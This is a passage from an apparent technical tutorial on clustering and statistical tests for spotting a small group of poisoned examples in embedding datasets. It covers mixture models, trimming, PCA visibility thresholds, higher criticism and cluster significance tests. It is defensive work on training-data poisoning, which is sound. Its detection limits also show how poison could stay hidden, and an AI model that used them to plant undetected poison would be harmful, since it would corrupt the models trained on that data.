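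Collecting more data does not settle K either. BIC's tendency to split an irregular cluster into several Gaussian components gets stronger with more data, because the benefit of a better fit is proportional to n while the penalty grows only like log n. The number of components can grow without limit. In 10 dimensions with the diagonal covariances used earlier, an extra component adds 21 parameters, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by about 0.07 per example when n is 1,000, 0.01 when n is 10,000, and 0.001 when n is 100,000. A new small component in a large dataset is therefore weak evidence of an anomaly.

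Another criterion, ICL, errs in the opposite direction. Hennig notes that it merges components which still look like separate clusters.

### Trimming

The most direct remedy is to leave the worst-fitting points out of the fit, so that a discarded outlier can't shift a cluster's mean. In trimmed k-means and TCLUST, a related method that also estimates a covariance matrix for each cluster, the user chooses what fraction to trim. Each round of TCLUST ranks the points by their contribution to the objective, discards the fixed fraction that contributes least, and estimates the parameters from the rest (Zaccaria, García-Escudero and colleagues, 2024, *Cellwise outlier detection in heterogeneous populations*).

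The method requires the user to know K and roughly how many outliers there are. If the team in the running example trims 5%, the algorithm discards 50 examples, at most 10 of which are poisoned, so its precision is at most 20%. Precision could be zero if the poisoned examples form a tight group and K is large enough to give them their own component, because they then fit the model very well and the algorithm trims 50 clean examples instead.

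### A fixed noise density

The uniform noise component fails against extreme outliers because they stretch the range of the data and so lower the noise density everywhere. The remedy is to fix that density in advance. Coretto and Hennig (2017), in *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering*, call their version RIMLE. It fits

ψ(x) = π₀δ + Σₖ πₖ φ(x; μₖ, Sₖ)

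where π₀ is the weight of the noise and δ is a small constant. This is not a proper probability density, because a constant over all of space does not integrate to 1, but EM can still maximise the corresponding likelihood. A point counts as noise if δ, weighted by π₀, exceeds the weighted density of every cluster there.

Once an outlier is in the noise, moving it farther away makes no difference. The result depends instead on how many outliers there are and how close together they are. In the 50-point example, with a noise density of 0.0117, Hennig found that two outliers at 50 did not break the clustering but three did. Moving a point from the noise to a narrow component raises the log-likelihood by about 7 units. Two such gains total less than the 20 units that the second component contributes to the original data, and three total slightly more. When the original groups were around 0 and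 50, breaking the clustering took at least 11 outliers.

RIMLE assumes a fixed K and requires the user to set limits on the ratio between the largest and smallest variances and on the share of noise. Without a limit on noise, the clusters could shrink onto a few points while the noise component absorbed everything else. The user must also choose δ, though a companion method, OTRIMLE, chooses it from the data.

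Coretto and Hennig compared several methods on two artificial datasets with 20 dimensions. The first has 500 points, of which 187 are noise and the rest form five clusters. The second has 100 points, with two clusters of very different spread and two outliers. These are the shares of points that each method misclassified:

| Method | Five clusters, 37% noise | Two clusters, two outliers |
|---|---|---|
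| Gaussian mixture (mclust) | 61.4% | 2% |
| The same with uniform noise | 38% | 47% |
| TCLUST, trimming the expected share of noise | 49% | 11% |
| DBSCAN, best settings found | 26% | 0% |
| RIMLE, δ chosen from the data | 8.8% | 0% |

TCLUST found none of the five clusters in the first dataset, even though it was given the expected share of noise. In the second dataset, the plain mixture misclassified only the two outliers, but its 2% error rate is misleading because its parameter estimates were badly wrong.

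Coretto and Hennig chose these two datasets to illustrate problems with existing methods, so I would not read the table as a general ranking. In their larger simulation study, every method performed best in at least one setting, though OTRIMLE was the most satisfactory overall.

### Single bad numbers

Trimming and noise components accept or reject whole examples, which wastes good data when many examples each contain a few wrong numbers. If each number has a 5% chance of being corrupted, about 40% of examples with 10 numbers contain at least one bad one. With 768 numbers and a 1% chance, almost every example does.

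Zaccaria and colleagues propose cellGMM, a mixture model that detects bad cells, meaning single entries in the data table. For each cell, the algorithm compares the likelihood of the example with and without it. If including the cell lowers the likelihood by more than a penalty, the algorithm flags it, treats it as missing and estimates its value from the example's other numbers. The number of flagged cells can vary, but at least 75% of the cells in each column must count as reliable. K is again fixed, and the user again limits the ratio of the variances.

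Puchhammer, Wilms and Filzmoser (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Multi-Group Gaussian Mixture Modeling with Flexible Group Reassignment*, extended breakdown theory to bad cells for a related model whose examples arrive in labelled groups. With the 75% rule, breaking the estimated means takes bad cells in about a quarter of a group's entries for some variable. The proof assumes an ideal case in which the clusters are extremely far apart on every variable. It also assumes that most of each group belongs together, so it does not cover clustering without labels.

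In simulations with 10% bad cells, 10 variables and 100 examples in each of two groups, cellGMM was among the most reliable methods at estimating covariances, while methods without protection against bad cells got worse as the bad values became more extreme. But cellGMM did not get better at flagging bad cells when they became easier to distinguish.

Cellwise methods make sense for faulty sensors or survey answers. They look less suitable for poisoned text, because changing a text usually changes many numbers in its embedding at once. Reducing the dimension before clustering would also spread a single bad number over several new coordinates.

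### An outlier group or a small cluster?

All these remedies are meant to stop a small set of points from influencing the clustering, but a team looking for poisoned data wants such a set to show up. Hennig argues that these aims conflict because a method that can withstand a given fraction of added points will also fail to give proper weight to a genuine cluster smaller than that fraction. If 10 distant examples form a cluster and two similar clusters merge to make room for it, the estimates have broken down by the formal definition, but the result may be what the user wanted.

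Hennig considers several ways to tell a group of outliers from a cluster, and each has problems:

- Outliers could be groups in sparse regions. But then a very spread-out Gaussian component would also count as outliers.
- Outliers could be groups that don't look Gaussian. But nobody can judge the shape of a very small group, and real clusters aren't exactly Gaussian either.
- Outliers could be groups that lie farther from the clusters than the clusters lie from each other. But strong separation is usually a sign of a good cluster.
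- Every outlying point could simply count as a cluster, if necessary a cluster of one. But then many of the clusters have no useful meaning.

The remaining option is to set a minimum size, below which a group counts as outliers. Hennig considers this one of the easier settings to interpret, certainly easier than a limit on covariance ratios, but the user has to supply it. As with HDBSCAN, a minimum of 15 keeps the 10 poisoned examples from forming a cluster. A minimum of 5 lets them form one, but then any five similar recipes can too. If the team expects an attacker to need at least a certain number of examples, it can sensibly base the minimum on that number. This doesn't make every group above the minimum suspicious, and it leaves open whether poisoned examples must form a group at all.

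The team should also decide in advance how to count the noise set when comparing clusterings. Hennig points out that the usual similarity measures either ignore noise or treat it as one more cluster. If one run puts 10 examples in the noise set and the next puts the same 10 in a regular cluster, these measures may show perfect agreement, even though only the first run marked them as outliers.

### Which deletions matter most?

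An attacker may also delete examples, or a defender may remove the wrong ones. To find the worst possible deletion of 10 examples out of 1,000, one would have to refit the model for about 2.6 × 10²³ different subsets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a fast approximation. Each example gets a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it is not. For a quantity of interest φ, such as one estimated parameter, they use the linear approximation

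φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)ψᵢ

where φ(1) is the value on the full data and ψᵢ is the rate at which φ changes with the weight of example i. To find the deletions that increase φ most, one sorts the examples by ψᵢ and removes those with the most negative values. Refitting the model once without them gives an actual change, so the largest possible change must be at least that big.

In one application from economics, a Mexican study of microcredit with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to 0.4. Removing 15 changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

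Estimates can be this sensitive even when there are no outliers and the model is correct, and the sensitivity persists in large samples. If the ψᵢ follow a normal distribution, deleting the 1% of the data that moves an estimate most shifts it by about 0.84 standard errors with 1,000 examples and about 8.4 with 100,000, because the standard error shrinks while the shift stays about the same size. The deleted share is fixed here, unlike the √n threshold for ties between clusterings, which becomes a smaller share of the data as the sample grows.

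Broderick and colleagues cover maximum likelihood estimates in general, so the metric should apply to a Gaussian mixture under certain conditions. The estimate has to solve a set of equations, each a sum of one smooth term per example. For a mixture, these equations set the slope of the log-likelihood to zero, so K and the covariance form have to stay fixed, and the solution can't be at a limit such as the minimum width. The matrix of derivatives of those equations also has to be invertible, which fails if two components coincide or one has no weight. φ has to be smooth too. A cluster's mean, its weight or an example's membership probability would qualify, but a hard label or the K chosen by BIC would not.

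Even then, the approximation tracks small shifts in one solution and can't predict a jump to another. Suppose the second of two components describes only the 10 poisoned examples, so its weight is 0.01. Deleting one of them lowers the weight by about 0.001, and the approximation predicts that deleting all 10 lowers it almost to zero. But a refit with K = 2 still fits two components, and the second may now describe half of the clean data, with a weight near 0.5. The single refit that Broderick and colleagues recommend would reveal this jump, which can't be seen from the sorted list of ψᵢ alone.

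## What goes wrong with few examples and many dimensions?

With 1,000 examples of 768 numbers each, a Gaussian mixture has more parameters than the data can determine, and it can miss a small poisoned group even if that group lies eight or nine standard deviations from the rest. Constraining the model or reducing the dimension helps, but both rely on assumptions about what the anomaly looks like.

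### Counting parameters

In d dimensions, each component needs d numbers for its mean and d(d + 1)/2 for its covariance matrix, which is symmetric. The K weights add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free. The total is

K(d + d(d + 1)/2) + K − 1

For K = 2 and d = 768, this comes to 592,129 parameters. The whole dataset contains 768,000 numbers, or about 1.3 per parameter. In 10 dimensions, the same model has only 131 parameters.

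The covariances cause the most trouble. A cluster of m examples varies in at most m − 1 directions, so 10 poisoned examples have zero variance in at least 759 of the 768 directions. Larger clusters have the same problem. If two clusters divide 1,000 examples between them, the smaller has at most 500, so it has zero variance in at least 269 directions.

The likelihood becomes infinite when a cluster is flat, meaning that its examples don't vary in some directions. EM can increase the likelihood without limit by shrinking one component in those directions while the other component covers the remaining data, because the Gaussian density divides by the square root of the covariance's determinant, which is zero for a flat cluster. In one dimension, this happens only when a component shrinks onto a single point. In 768 dimensions, any set of 768 or fewer examples is flat. A huge number of unrelated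 splits have infinite likelihood, so the team can't learn which examples belong together by maximising it.

The usual solution is to restrict the covariances. Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, mention diagonal, block-diagonal and factor-analytic forms as typical choices. Here are some common options for K = 2 and d = 768:

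| Covariance | Parameters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full, one per cluster | 592,129 | Clusters are bell-shaped |
| Full, shared | 296,833 | All clusters have the same size, shape and tilt |
| Five factors per cluster | 10,733 | Five hidden factors explain all correlations within a cluster |
| Diagonal, one per cluster | 3,073 | No correlations within a cluster |
| One variance per cluster | 1,539 | Clusters are round |

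These assumptions can easily be wrong for poisoned data. If an attacker wrote all 10 poisoned examples from one template, they vary much less than the clean ones, and a shared covariance can't represent that difference. A diagonal covariance can't represent a cluster whose dimensions are correlated, so the model may split that cluster into several components.

Most of these models still need a minimum standard deviation, and in high dimensions this setting can matter more than the data. With full covariances, a component for the 10 poisoned examples has the minimum standard deviation in 759 directions. Making that minimum ten times smaller raises the log-density of each of these examples by about 1,750, while moving an example from the centre of a cluster to 10 standard deviations away lowers its log-density by only 50.

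BIC has the opposite problem, because it penalizes every parameter. With diagonal covariances, a second component adds 1,537 parameters, so the log-likelihood has to rise by about 5,300 to offset the penalty. If the poisoned examples vary as much as the clean ones, they would have to lie roughly 30 standard deviations from the clean ones before BIC favored a separate component for them.

### Distances become alike

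k-means has no covariances to estimate, but it relies on distances, which become less informative as the dimension grows. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain this with the volume of a ball. The share of the volume that lies more than 1% of the radius below the surface is 0.99 to the power d. That is 90% in 10 dimensions and 0.04% in 768, so nearly everything is in a thin shell.

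Something similar happens to bell-shaped data. Suppose the clean examples have independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the 768 dimensions. Their distance from the centre is then about 27.7, give or take 0.7. An example shifted by 8 standard deviations in one direction is an extreme outlier along that direction, but its distance from the centre is typically about 28.8, which is within the normal range.

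Distances between pairs behave the same way. Two clean examples are about 39.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. In 10 dimensions, they would be about 4.4 apart, with about the same standard deviation. A shift of 8 raises the typical distance between a clean and a poisoned example from 39.2 to only 40.0. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) report in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* that hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, succeeds once the squared separation exceeds a multiple of √d log n. Above that point, examples from the same group are reliably closer to each other than to examples from other groups.

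However, near-copies are easier to find in high dimensions. If the poisoned examples vary half as much as the clean ones in every direction, they are about 19.6 apart from each other, roughly 20 standard deviations below the usual distance. A careless attacker who reuses a template may therefore be easy to catch. A group that is shifted but just as varied as the clean data is hard to detect.

Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, so they behave as if they had fewer than 768 dimensions. These figures therefore probably overstate the effect.

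### All in one cluster, or each on its own

A Bayesian mixture model avoids the infinite likelihood by averaging over the parameters instead of looking for the single best fit. It starts with prior probabilities for the parameters and for every way of dividing the examples into clusters, then uses the data to compute a posterior probability for each division.

Chandra and colleagues proved that this can fail too. They kept the number of examples fixed and let the dimension grow without limit. Whatever the true clusters are, if each cluster has its own covariance, the posterior probability that all the examples belong to one cluster tends to 1. If the clusters share a covariance, the posterior probability that every example is alone in its cluster tends to 1. In the running example, the team would have no suspects in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

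The proof compares each division of the data with the one obtained by merging two of its clusters. Giving every cluster its own covariance adds so many parameters that the model's built-in penalty for complexity always favours merging. A model with one shared covariance is too simple, and the comparison always favours splitting.

The theorem's conditions are mild:

- The prior must give every possible division some probability.
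- For the two Gaussian cases, the priors on means and covariances must be of the standard conjugate kind, with settings that stay well behaved as the dimension grows.
- The squared length of each example must grow no faster than the dimension.
- No example may come close to being a linear combination of the others.

The last condition requires at least as many dimensions as examples, so the theorem doesn't directly cover 1,000 examples in 768 dimensions. It is more relevant to a set of 100 examples, or to gradients with millions of dimensions. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that the behaviour appears quickly as the dimension grows. Longer sampling runs wouldn't help, because the theorem is about the exact posterior. Other researchers had blamed sampling algorithms that explore the possible clusterings too slowly.

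Zhou, Gu and Dunson (2026) found the same problem in binary data (*Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles*). In their example, every entry is the toss of a fair coin, so there is only one cluster. They fit a mixture in which each cluster has its own probability of a 1 for each entry, with a uniform prior on these probabilities. As the number of entries grows, the posterior puts every observation in a cluster of its own.

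Under the uniform prior, two observations from the same cluster should agree on two-thirds of their entries, and two from different clusters on half. Entries that are fair coin flips agree half of the time, so the model favours putting the two observations in different clusters. Each entry adds 0.059 on average to the log-odds of separate clusters, so 768 entries add about 45, which multiplies the odds by more than 10¹⁹.

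Chandra and colleagues' remedy is to cluster a few hidden variables instead of the observed numbers. Their model, Lamb, assumes that each example is

y = Λη + noise

where η is a short list of latent variables, Λ is a matrix that translates them into the observed numbers, and the clusters are Gaussian mixture components for η. Every additional observed number now gives more information about the same few latent variables, so a higher dimension helps. They proved that the posterior approaches the one that a user who knew η exactly would get. This assumes that the model for the observed numbers is right, that the noise has the same variance everywhere, within known limits, and that the number of latent variables is known. The latent values must also stay bounded, and each latent variable must keep influencing the data as more numbers are added. A trigger that affects only a few coordinates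 might not meet that last condition.

In a test on 531 cells from seven cell lines, with 7,666 gene measurements per cell, Lamb scored 0.977 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. Principal components followed by k-means scored 0.734. But Lamb produced 12 clusters instead of seven. It put two cells each in their own cluster and split another cell line into four clusters, the smallest containing a single cell. Such fragments hardly affect the score, and Chandra and colleagues considered them harmless for identifying cell types. But they would be false alarms for a team that treats small clusters as suspect.

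### When does a small group become visible?

The usual way to reduce the dimension, keeping the directions along which the examples vary most, is called principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and the poison shifts them by a vector Δ, while the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The covariance of the mixed data is

I + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The variance is therefore 1 + β in the direction of the shift, where β = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

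With unlimited data, PCA would find that direction for any β above zero. In a finite sample, pure noise also produces directions with high variance. If d and n are both large, the sample variances of pure noise range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the range is 0.015 to 3.5, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction.

Bandeira and colleagues derive the point at which the shift stands out from this range. Let λ be the sample variance of a direction that the shift has pulled above the noise, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be the sample variances of the noise alone. The direction of the shift has no special relation to the noise, so it overlaps about equally with all the noise directions. This gives the equation

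(1/d) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/β

The left side is largest when λ is at the upper edge of the noise, where it equals 1/√(d/n), and it falls as λ increases. A solution above the edge therefore exists only if 1/β is smaller than 1/√(d/n). In other words, the group becomes visible when

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > √(d/n)

This agrees with work on spiked covariance models, in which a few directions have extra variance. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) proves the same threshold for a signal with any distribution that has a finite fourth moment, including a signal that takes one value for clean examples and another for poisoned ones. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

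The table shows how many standard deviations a group has to be shifted in 768 dimensions:

| Examples | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Always 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 29.6 |

If the fraction of poisoned examples stays the same, more data makes them easier to see. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that every such signal becomes visible as d/n goes to zero. But if the number of poisoned examples stays at 10, the shift needed to see them grows in proportion to the fourth root of n, so collecting more clean data makes them harder to see, as it does with k-means.

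Near the threshold, detection also depends on the sample. With a shift of 10 and 1,000 examples, the formula requires at least 9 poisoned examples. If each example has a 1% chance of being poisoned, about a third of samples contain fewer than 9. Nadler showed that there is no sharp threshold in finite samples, but that the leading direction can suddenly stop aligning with the signal and become random. This happens when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the signal. Adding or removing one or two poisoned examples could cause this change.

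Just above the threshold, PCA finds the shift's direction only roughly. By Nadler's formula, the leading direction in the running example captures about 12% of the shift's squared length when the shift is 10, and about 63% when it is 15.

Noise also increases the distance at which k-means can isolate the poisoned group in the unreduced data, an effect not included in the earlier figure of 8σ. When every true variance is 1, the widest direction in the sample still has a variance of about 3.5, so splitting the clean data in half along that direction reduces the k-means error much more than the true variance would imply. A rough calculation suggests that the poisoned group has to be at least 13 standard deviations away before isolating it reduces the error more than splitting the clean data does.

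### Visible directions can still be discarded

Using PCA to reduce each example from 768 numbers to 10 removes most of the noise and makes it feasible to fit a mixture model. This helps a lot if the 10 directions kept include the one that distinguishes the anomalous examples. But PCA ranks directions by variance, and a rare group adds little variance, so PCA may discard that direction.

Ordinary training data varies in many ways, such as topic, language and length. Suppose the clean examples cover two equally common topics whose centres are 5 standard deviations apart. This adds 25/4, or 6.25, to the variance along the line between them. A group making up 1% of the data would have to be shifted by about 25 standard deviations to add as much. If the data contains ten ordinary differences of this size, the 10 kept directions may all describe them. Step 2 of the pipeline would then remove the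 difference between the clean examples and a poisoned group shifted by 12 standard deviations, even though that shift is above the visibility threshold.

The anomaly can also be lost when we keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance, which is how Chandra and colleagues choose the number of latent variables. A group that makes up 1% of the data and is shifted by 12 adds 1.4 to a total noise variance of 768, which is less than 0.2%. Random directions are worse on average. Ten of them keep about 1.3% of the shift's squared length, so a shift of 12 shrinks to about 1.4.

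Bandeira and colleagues describe a better way to decide how many directions to keep. The method shuffles each variable separately across the examples, which destroys any structure but preserves the noise. It then keeps only the directions along which the original data vary more than the shuffled data do along any direction. This could retain a weak direction that a fixed limit of 10 would drop, but it can't recover one below the visibility threshold.

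Whitening rescales the data so that the noise is equal in all directions. Using it to detect poison requires an estimate of the ordinary variation that excludes the poisoned examples. Whitening with the covariance of the whole contaminated dataset gives every direction the same variance, including the poisoned one, so a second PCA can't pick that direction out.

### Could a better method find the group?

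The visibility threshold is a limit on PCA. Other methods may do better, but there is little room for improvement with two equally large groups. For that case, *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios* (2022) puts the limit for every clustering method at the PCA threshold. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, also report no gap between what is possible and what fast algorithms can do when there are two groups.

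With many groups, there is a gap. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) showed that clustering can be possible in principle below the PCA threshold, and conjectured that it is computationally hard there. Even and colleagues studied the case with at least as many dimensions as examples and groups of similar size. Ignoring constants and logarithms of n, they found these limits on the squared separation:

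- Any method needs at least √(dK log K / n), or log K if that is larger.
- Known fast methods need √(dK² / n), or √d if that is smaller.

Exact k-means reaches the first limit, but it has to find the best possible partition, and no known fast algorithm can do this in general. With 100 groups and plenty of examples, fast methods need the groups to be about twice as far apart.

The evidence that no fast method can close the gap comes from low-degree polynomials, a class of calculations that matches the best known fast algorithms on many problems. Carpentier and Verzelen note that researchers recently disproved the standard version of the conjecture that these polynomials are as powerful as all fast algorithms. They still consider the polynomials' failure on a problem one of the strongest available arguments that the problem is hard.

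The limits change again when there are more groups than dimensions, as there could be after the data is reduced to 10 dimensions. Methods based on distances or PCA then need a squared separation of about √d, however many examples there are. Methods based on higher moments can separate much closer groups, but they need far more examples. A later paper by Carpentier and Verzelen, *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026), puts the number of examples needed for randomly placed centres at K³ or somewhat more, which is at least 125,000 for 50 groups.

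All these results for many groups assume groups of comparable size, so they don't show what is possible for a 1% group. A rough calculation suggests that a gap exists there too. Suppose the team knew that exactly 10 examples were poisoned and tried every set of 10, looking for the one whose mean is farthest from the rest. Some of the 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets would have distant means by chance, but a shift of about 7.5 should still stand out, whereas PCA needs 9.4. At a billion sets per second, the search would take about 8 million years. Another algorithm might get the same result much faster, but the work on balanced groups doesn't show whether one exists.

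### Detecting poison without locating it

Detecting that a dataset is contaminated can be easier than identifying the contaminated examples. Donoho and Jin (2004) studied this in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, using a single number per example. In their model, clean examples follow a standard normal distribution, and a contaminated fraction ε follows the same distribution with its mean shifted by μ.

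Their test, higher criticism, builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. If a researcher runs 250 tests and 11 are significant at the 5% level, that is no discovery, because chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels α and takes the largest standardised excess:

HC = max over α of √n (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Yuri Ingster had already worked out how large the shift must be for any test to succeed. If ε = n⁻ᵇ and μ = √(2r log n), detection is possible in large samples when r exceeds b − 1/2 for b between 1/2 and 3/4, or (1 − √(1 − b))² for b between 3/4 and 1. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism, which doesn't require knowing ε or μ, succeeds whenever r is above this boundary. Locating the shifted examples requires r to exceed b, so when r is between the boundary and b, contamination can be detected but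 not located.

One of their simulations used a million examples, including 1,000 poisoned ones with a shift of 2.04. The most informative count is of examples beyond about twice the shift, or 4.08. Around 23 clean examples lie beyond that point by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the poison adds around 21. This excess is clear evidence of contamination, but about half of the examples beyond 4.08 are clean, and 98% of the poisoned ones lie below it.

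For 10 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the formulas require a shift of about 1.5 to detect the poisoning and 3.0 to locate the poisoned examples. The detection figure is too optimistic for such a small sample. With a shift of 1.5, typically fewer than one poisoned example would lie beyond 3.0, along with one or two clean ones. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can take enormous samples. The location figure is more realistic. With a shift of 3.0, a cutoff at 3.0 would catch about 5 of the 10 poisoned examples and flag one or two clean ones.

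This test needs a shift of only 3.0, compared with 9.4 for PCA, because it assumes that the team already knows which direction to examine. Knowing the direction, for instance from an earlier attack, would help much more than a better clustering algorithm. The theory is less complete when each example has many numbers and the direction is unknown. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to work optimally in several dimensions.

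The test also assumes that the clean distribution is known exactly. If the simulation with a million examples had no poison but the clean data had a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, about 51 examples would lie beyond 4.08, more than the 43 or so expected with the poison. A team that can estimate the clean distribution only from untrusted data could easily make an error of that size.

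## How can a real cluster be told from an accident of the sample?

A significance test can help, but only if it accounts for the algorithm having picked the groups to look different. Even a valid test shows only that two groups differ, which is also true of groups of ordinary examples on different topics. Most available tests have little power to detect a group as small as 10 examples in 1,000.

### Why an ordinary test fails

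k-means with K = 2 returns two groups from any dataset. Suppose 1,000 clean examples lie along a line and follow a standard normal distribution. k-means cuts them near zero. The two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the means are about 42 standard errors apart. A t-test would treat this as overwhelming evidence of two groups. With only 20 examples, the gap would still be about 6 standard errors. The t-test goes wrong because its reference distribution describes groups that someone fixed before seeing the data.

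In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) measured the false positive rate by drawing datasets of 30 to 200 points from a single Gaussian. They split each dataset into three clusters with k-means and compared two of the clusters with Hotelling's test, the version of the t-test for several dimensions. A valid test at the 5% level would find a difference in 5% of the datasets, but this one found a difference in 85% to 100%, depending on the setting. They also took 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs, reduced the text embeddings to 20 dimensions, and used k-means with K = 2 to split them into groups of 41 and 34. The ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³.

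*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) showed that clustering half of the data and running the test on the other half also fails. The second half has no cluster labels, so its examples have to be assigned to clusters by their positions, which again makes the groups look different. In the earlier example of points on a line, cutting 1,000 fresh examples at zero again gives two halves whose means are 42 standard errors apart.

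### SigClust

Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron introduced SigClust in 2008 for data with many dimensions and few examples. It compares the k-means split with splits of simulated data that have no clusters. The measure is the cluster index, the sum of squared distances to the two cluster centres divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. A lower index means a stronger split. The procedure has four steps:

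1. Split the data with k-means and compute the index.
2. Estimate the variance of the data along each principal direction.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size from a single Gaussian with those variances, and split each one with k-means.
4. Take the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as the real one. This is the p-value.

The second step is the hard one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, showed that the best split of a very large Gaussian sample has the index

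1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / Σⱼ λⱼ

where λ₁ is the largest variance and the sum runs over all directions. A stretched Gaussian therefore has a low index without containing any clusters, and the test has to get the amount of stretching right.

The original method often got it wrong. Suppose 100 examples have 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The widest direction has 9.1% of the total variance, so the formula gives an index of 0.942. But 100 examples vary in at most 99 directions. The original method raised the other 901 variances from zero to 1 and left the 99 inflated ones unchanged, which nearly doubled the total. The widest direction's estimated share fell to about 5.5% and the expected index rose to about 0.965, so unclustered data looked strongly clustered. When Huang and colleagues simulated this case 100 times, the original test rejected the true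 null hypothesis every time.

Their alternative, soft thresholding, subtracts a constant from the large variances to bring the total back down. It fails in other cases. With a variance of 10 in the widest direction, it rejected 70 times out of 100. They recommend running both methods and keeping the lower index from each simulated pair. Over 31 settings, this combined version never rejected more than 5 times out of 100 at the 5% level, and in most settings it never rejected at all, but it has less power to detect real clusters.

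SigClust defines a cluster as data from one Gaussian, so a small p-value means only that the data are not Gaussian. Huang and colleagues note that data spread evenly over a disc give a significant result. Text embeddings are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, so a large enough clean dataset may well give a significant result too. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes a null distribution that needs only a single peak.

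A large p-value can also mislead. The combined method gave a p-value of 1 for luminal A and luminal B, two subtypes of breast cancer. Huang and colleagues describe them as a single stretched Gaussian that contains an important clinical division.

For a team looking for poisoned data, the main problem is that the poisoned group may be small. *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters* (Keefe and Marron, 2023) describes 551 kidney tumours, three of which lie clearly apart from the rest. k-means does not isolate those three with K = 2 or K = 3. Three points contribute almost nothing to the total variance, so separating them leaves the cluster index close to 1, and SigClust cannot confirm the group however odd it looks.

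Keefe and Marron's remedy is to divide each cluster's sum of squares by a power g of the cluster's size. With g = 0.5, each of 10 poisoned examples would count about ten times as much as each of 990 clean ones. In a toy dataset with 60 points and two outliers, the ordinary index was 1.1 standard deviations above the average for simulated data, which is the wrong direction for detection, while the weighted index was 7.2 below. With g = 1, however, the method tends to split off one or two outliers even when there are no clusters. Keefe and Marron suggest trying 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and using the strongest result. Picking the best of three results makes a false positive more likely, so a careful team would apply the same rule to every simulated dataset.

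### Testing with the clusters taken into account

Gao and colleagues keep the original data and change the reference distribution. They compare the observed gap between two clusters only with gaps at which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. To find those gaps, they slide the two clusters together and apart along the line between their centres, leaving everything else in place, and note where the clustering stays the same. If S is the set of such gaps, the p-value is

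p = P(φ ≥ observed gap and φ in S) / P(φ in S)

where φ follows the distribution that the gap would have for two groups fixed in advance with equal means.

For example, suppose two clusters of 20 points each in two dimensions have noise of standard deviation 1 and centres 1.6 apart. The ordinary p-value is about 3 in a million. The corrected p-value is 0.45 if the algorithm returns these clusters for any gap above 1.55, but 0.0004 if it returns them for any gap above 1.0. The corrected p-value depends on how far the clusters could move towards each other before the algorithm grouped the points differently.

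The method assumes independent Gaussian observations with a known covariance. Gao and colleagues tried it on 600 immune cells of a single type, which hierarchical clustering had split into three clusters. The ordinary p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰, while the corrected ones ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, all the corrected p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. But the test can miss real differences. In penguin data, three pairs of clusters from different species had corrected p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, because the observed gap was close to the edge of S.

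In practice the covariance is unknown, and estimating it from the same data makes the test less reliable. In Chen and Gao's simulations with k-means, an estimate from within the clusters was too small and raised the false positive rate from 5% to 16%. An estimate from the whole sample was too large, because it included the gap between the true groups. With that estimate, the test detected 18% of real differences in one setting, compared with 78% with the true covariance.

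Chen and Gao's own test needs no estimate. It randomly rearranges the points of the two clusters while preserving their joint mean and covariance, and keeps the arrangements for which the algorithm returns the same clusters. It then counts how many of these are at least as separated as the real data. In the same simulations, the test had a false positive rate of 5.7% and detected 99% of the real differences. For the 75 negative reviews, it gave a p-value of 0.14. When Chen and Gao clustered 300 reviews of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, all three pairs of clusters had p-values of 0.005 or less.

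That last result is correct, and it is also a warning, since a review about acne is not an anomaly. Several other limits matter for a detector:

- The two clusters must together have at least two more members than there are dimensions, so 768 dimensions require 770 examples.
- The team has to fix the pair of clusters in advance or test every pair. Testing only the most suspicious-looking pair brings the original problem back.
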